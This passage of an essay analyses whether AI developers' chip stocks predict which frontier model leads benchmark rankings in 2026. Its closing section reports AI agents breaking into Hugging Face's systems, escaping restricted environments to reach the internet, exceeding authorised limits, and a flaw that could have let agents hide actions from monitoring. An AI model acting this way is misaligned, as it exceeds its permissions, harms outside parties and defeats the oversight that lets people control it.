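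It matters much more if growth in compute later stops. Progress would then slow gradually, because a developer with a fixed stock of compute can still run new experiments every year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency currently grows 3.5-fold a year. If discoveries are proportional to experiment compute, their equation with a λ ÷ β of 0.95 gives an efficiency gain of about 2.2-fold in the first year of a flat stock, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

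A developer could also give a larger share of its chips to one model. Raising that share from 20% to 60% would triple the model's training compute and add about 7 ECI points. This would be a one-time gain, and it would leave fewer chips for experiments and customers.

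## Whether the developer with the most chips leads

Ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the developer with the most chips should have the best model if all developers use their chips equally well. In 2026 the lead changed several times, mostly between OpenAI, which had the largest estimated stock at the end of 2025, and Anthropic, which had about a third fewer chips.

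### Chip stocks beside model scores

Epoch AI sets the ECI's scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. It refits the whole index when new results arrive, so older scores can shift slightly.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes a rival index. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the index's fifth version on October 27, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. The September scores below come from a company post about an older version, so they cannot be compared with the later scores.

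The table shows Epoch AI's median estimates of chip stocks alongside the score of each developer's best model. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and a dash means the comparison left the developer out. The November scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Where Artificial Analysis did not list a developer among the leaders, the table gives the highest score that developer could have had.

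| Developer | Chips used, Dec 2025 (H100e) | ECI, late 2025 | ECI, Sept 2026 | Artificial Analysis, Sept 7, 2026 | Artificial Analysis, Oct 27, 2026 | Artificial Analysis, Nov 17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 155 | 166 | 53 | 57 | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 153 | – | 47 or less | 50 | 60 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 152 | 164 | 53 | 58 | 65 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | – | – | 48 | 50 or less | below 62 |
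| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | – | – | 47 or less | 50 or less | below 62 |

Five developers are too few for a firm correlation. If Meta was fourth in November and SpaceXAI fifth, the order of the models resembles the order of the chip stocks fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.7. But 14 of the 120 possible orders of five names match the chip order at least that closely, so a random order would do so 12% of the time. If SpaceXAI was ahead of Meta, that figure rises to 18%. The chip order is also uncertain, since there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more chips than DeepMind.

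Models also come out months after the chips that trained them went into service. In late 2025 the listed ECI scores of the three developers with the most chips followed the same order as their chip counts, but those models relied heavily on chips installed a year earlier. At the end of 2024 Anthropic probably had slightly fewer chips than Meta and about half as many as OpenAI. A year later it was only three ECI points behind OpenAI, and in February 2026 its Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on the other index, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

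### Why the lead keeps changing

GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, no model since has led for even a third as long. OpenAI's o1 came closest, with a little over three months.

In 2026 the margins were small. In April OpenAI led Google by 158 to 157, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads* (2026). In June Anthropic passed OpenAI by 161 to 160, which ProPakistani describes as its first lead on the ECI since 2024. OpenAI was ahead again in September. By late November the two best scores belonged to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

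The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, as Epoch AI calculates. OpenAI's two-point lead in September was therefore worth about seven weeks of progress. The difference in chips is worth about as much. If both companies put the same share of their stock into training, the slope from the previous section gives OpenAI an advantage of:

6.5 × ln(1.743 ÷ 1.190) = about 2.5 ECI points, or two months of progress

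Anthropic can cancel that advantage by releasing its next model two months after OpenAI's. OpenAI's larger lead in chips over SpaceXAI should matter more. OpenAI had 2.8 times as many, which by the same formula is worth nearly seven points, or six months.

Which model leads also depends on the test. Lee finds that in September GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on mathematics but trailed it by three points on software engineering. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new SemiAnalysis benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, but also described it as bad at software engineering.

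Rankings also depend on how long a model thinks. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. In November, Fable 5.2 led only at its highest setting. One step lower, it tied with its rivals at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Few customers will pay for the highest setting on routine work, so for many of them no model was ahead in November.

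### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

DeepMind's rank changed the most. On September 7, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had better models than DeepMind on the Artificial Analysis index. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place, which it held until Fable 5.2 passed it. DeepMind's chip stock can't have changed nearly that much in ten weeks, so the timing of releases must explain most of the change in rank.

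The gap between Meta's and Anthropic's models is the hardest to explain by chip counts. Their estimated stocks at the end of 2025 differed by 19%, which corresponds to about one ECI point, and the intervals around the two estimates overlap almost completely. But Meta's best model was five points behind Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index in September. Meta had spent part of 2025 hiring many new researchers, so its chips may have arrived before it had a team that could use them well.

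SpaceXAI's position fits its estimated chip stock better than its reputation for huge clusters. In late 2024 its Colossus 1 was the world's largest AI site, but SpaceXAI had the smallest total stock of the five developers because its rivals had chips at many sites. In 2026 it also rented a large part of its new capacity to Anthropic and Google, which helped both competitors train and serve models while SpaceXAI's own stock barely grew.

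*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025) treats chips as a requirement for competing at the frontier. It estimates that a frontier training system in 2024 had 100,000 H100s and cost $5 billion to $7 billion, and that a 1 GW system for 2026 would cost $35 billion to $45 billion. It argues that only the five developers in the table could pay for this and were also trying to build general AI. This part of the argument has held up fairly well, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took all the first places described above.

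The essay also predicted that only Google and OpenAI would clearly have enough compute in 2026. Anthropic turned out to have enough too, partly because it could rent compute. A developer seems to need a very large stock of chips to compete, but once several developers have one, the size of each stock is a much weaker predictor of who will lead.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Chinese developers' results are the strongest evidence against the idea that chips determine rank. In April 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions, the Chinese model Qwen3.5-Omni was three or four ECI points behind the leader, or about three months of progress.

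The difference in compute would suggest a much longer lag. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, spent $216 million on research and development compute in a year, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024. That 23-fold difference corresponds to about 20 ECI points, or a lag of about a year and a half. This calculation leaves out distillation and the methods that followers can copy once others have tested them.

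The true lag may also be longer than the ECI shows. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

The new version of the Artificial Analysis index partly tests this, since 60% of it now relies on private test sets or answers. With the change, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model widened from 3 to 12 points. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not yet have public weights. Among models that anyone could download, GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model scored highest with 32 points, 26 behind the leader. In September, GLM-5.3 had been at most 11 points behind.

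Private tests are probably only part of the reason. The new version also added scientific research tasks, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Chinese models may therefore be weaker in an area that the old version hardly measured. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line. A lag of a few months is therefore plausible for some kinds of work, but the lag in scientific research is probably much longer.

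### How much depends on the developer's methods

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to separate the effect of compute from the effect of the developer's skill. It compares models' benchmark performance after adjusting for training compute and release period, and attributes any remaining advantage to the developer. It finds that every major developer gets more performance from a unit of compute than small developers do.

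Compute efficiency also varies greatly between models from the same developer. Once each developer's average advantage is removed, models at the 90th percentile in the study turn compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. On the ECI slope used above, a 41-fold difference is worth about 24 points, ten times the advantage that OpenAI's extra chips should give it over Anthropic.

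This spread is a poor guide to how much flagship models differ. The study suggests that it may come from experiments, fine-tuning and models specialised for one field. These specialised models will look inefficient on a general test. Developers choose their flagships from many attempts, so the spread among flagships should be smaller. Even a modest part of the full spread, though, would be enough to reverse the order of OpenAI and Anthropic.

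The study also estimated that developers of larger models use compute less efficiently, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Studies of this kind provide little information about the models of 2026, because their developers mostly keep training compute secret.

Methods and chips are also hard to separate because better methods come from experiments that need chips. Part of the major developers' advantage could therefore come indirectly from having more chips. But good methods may not stay exclusive for long. A commenter on *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* gives the example of o1, whose approach to reasoning competitors soon reproduced, and doubts that any company could keep a new idea to itself for a year.

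### Customers, prices and revenue

A developer needs chips to run a model for customers as well as to train it. OpenAI serves around a billion people, according to Epoch AI. When a developer runs out of capacity, it has to limit how much each customer can use, raise prices, turn customers away or take chips from research.

Both leading companies were short of chips in 2026. Anthropic turned business away even while renting expensive short-term capacity. Epoch AI thinks demand from the two companies was the most likely cause of that year's tight supply and higher rental prices.

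OpenAI also limited how much people could use its models, despite having more chips. It promised in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that people could do more within their usage limits because the new models produce fewer tokens for the same task. A developer that halves the tokens per task can serve about twice as many tasks with the same chips, so this efficiency partly substitutes for having more chips.

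OpenAI's models have also been cheaper to use. In October Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index at $10.04 per task, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57 at $6.24. In November OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra, and its smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. A company with spare chips has more reason to cut prices, because it can serve the extra customers that lower prices attract. But more efficient models would also allow lower prices, and no published data show how much each factor contributed.

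Revenue can then pay for more chips. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the $21 billion that Anthropic added to its annualized revenue in the first quarter of 2026 would rent 1.4 million H100e, more than its stock at the end of 2025. A successful model can therefore change the chip ranking within a year or two, if suppliers have the capacity.

In this case the chips mostly came after the revenue. If Anthropic's stock of chips grew steadily towards its projected size for the end of 2026, it grew by only 30–40% in the quarter when revenue more than tripled. Judging by its IPO filing, the company's compute spending then rose from about $3.35 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second, slightly less than the $6 billion Epoch AI had cited from earlier reports. Revenue from its models, especially from their use in programming, had paid for the expansion.

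Any correlation between chips and rank is hard to interpret. A developer may lead because it has many chips, or it may have many chips because an earlier model sold well. The same is true of OpenAI's large stock of chips, which investors and cloud companies began to finance after ChatGPT succeeded.

### Safety pauses in 2026

More chips don't help a developer that decides its newest models are unsafe to train or release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

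OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, teams of its AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments, found previously unknown software flaws, and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on October 1.

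The direct loss of progress was small. Even if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for the 25 days of the two pauses, it would have lost about one ECI point at the usual pace. OpenAI still had to pay for its chips, and the spending path estimated earlier puts its compute cost at roughly $1.9 billion for the 11 days in September, although many of those chips continued to serve customers.

OpenAI's decision not to release a finished model probably affected the rankings more. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI released smaller GPT-6.1 models, but at the end of October its best model on the Artificial Analysis index was still GPT-6 Astra. That model was one point behind Anthropic's best,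 so a slightly better one would have put OpenAI first.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, but concerns about OpenAI's models continued. Thezvi considers the new model very intelligent but "pretty misaligned", and says it often goes beyond what the user asked for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with. PYMNTS reports that a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI restricts this model to approved security customers, which limits revenue no matter how many chips are available to run it.

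OpenAI could pause again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found further weaknesses inside OpenAI during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs by October 22.
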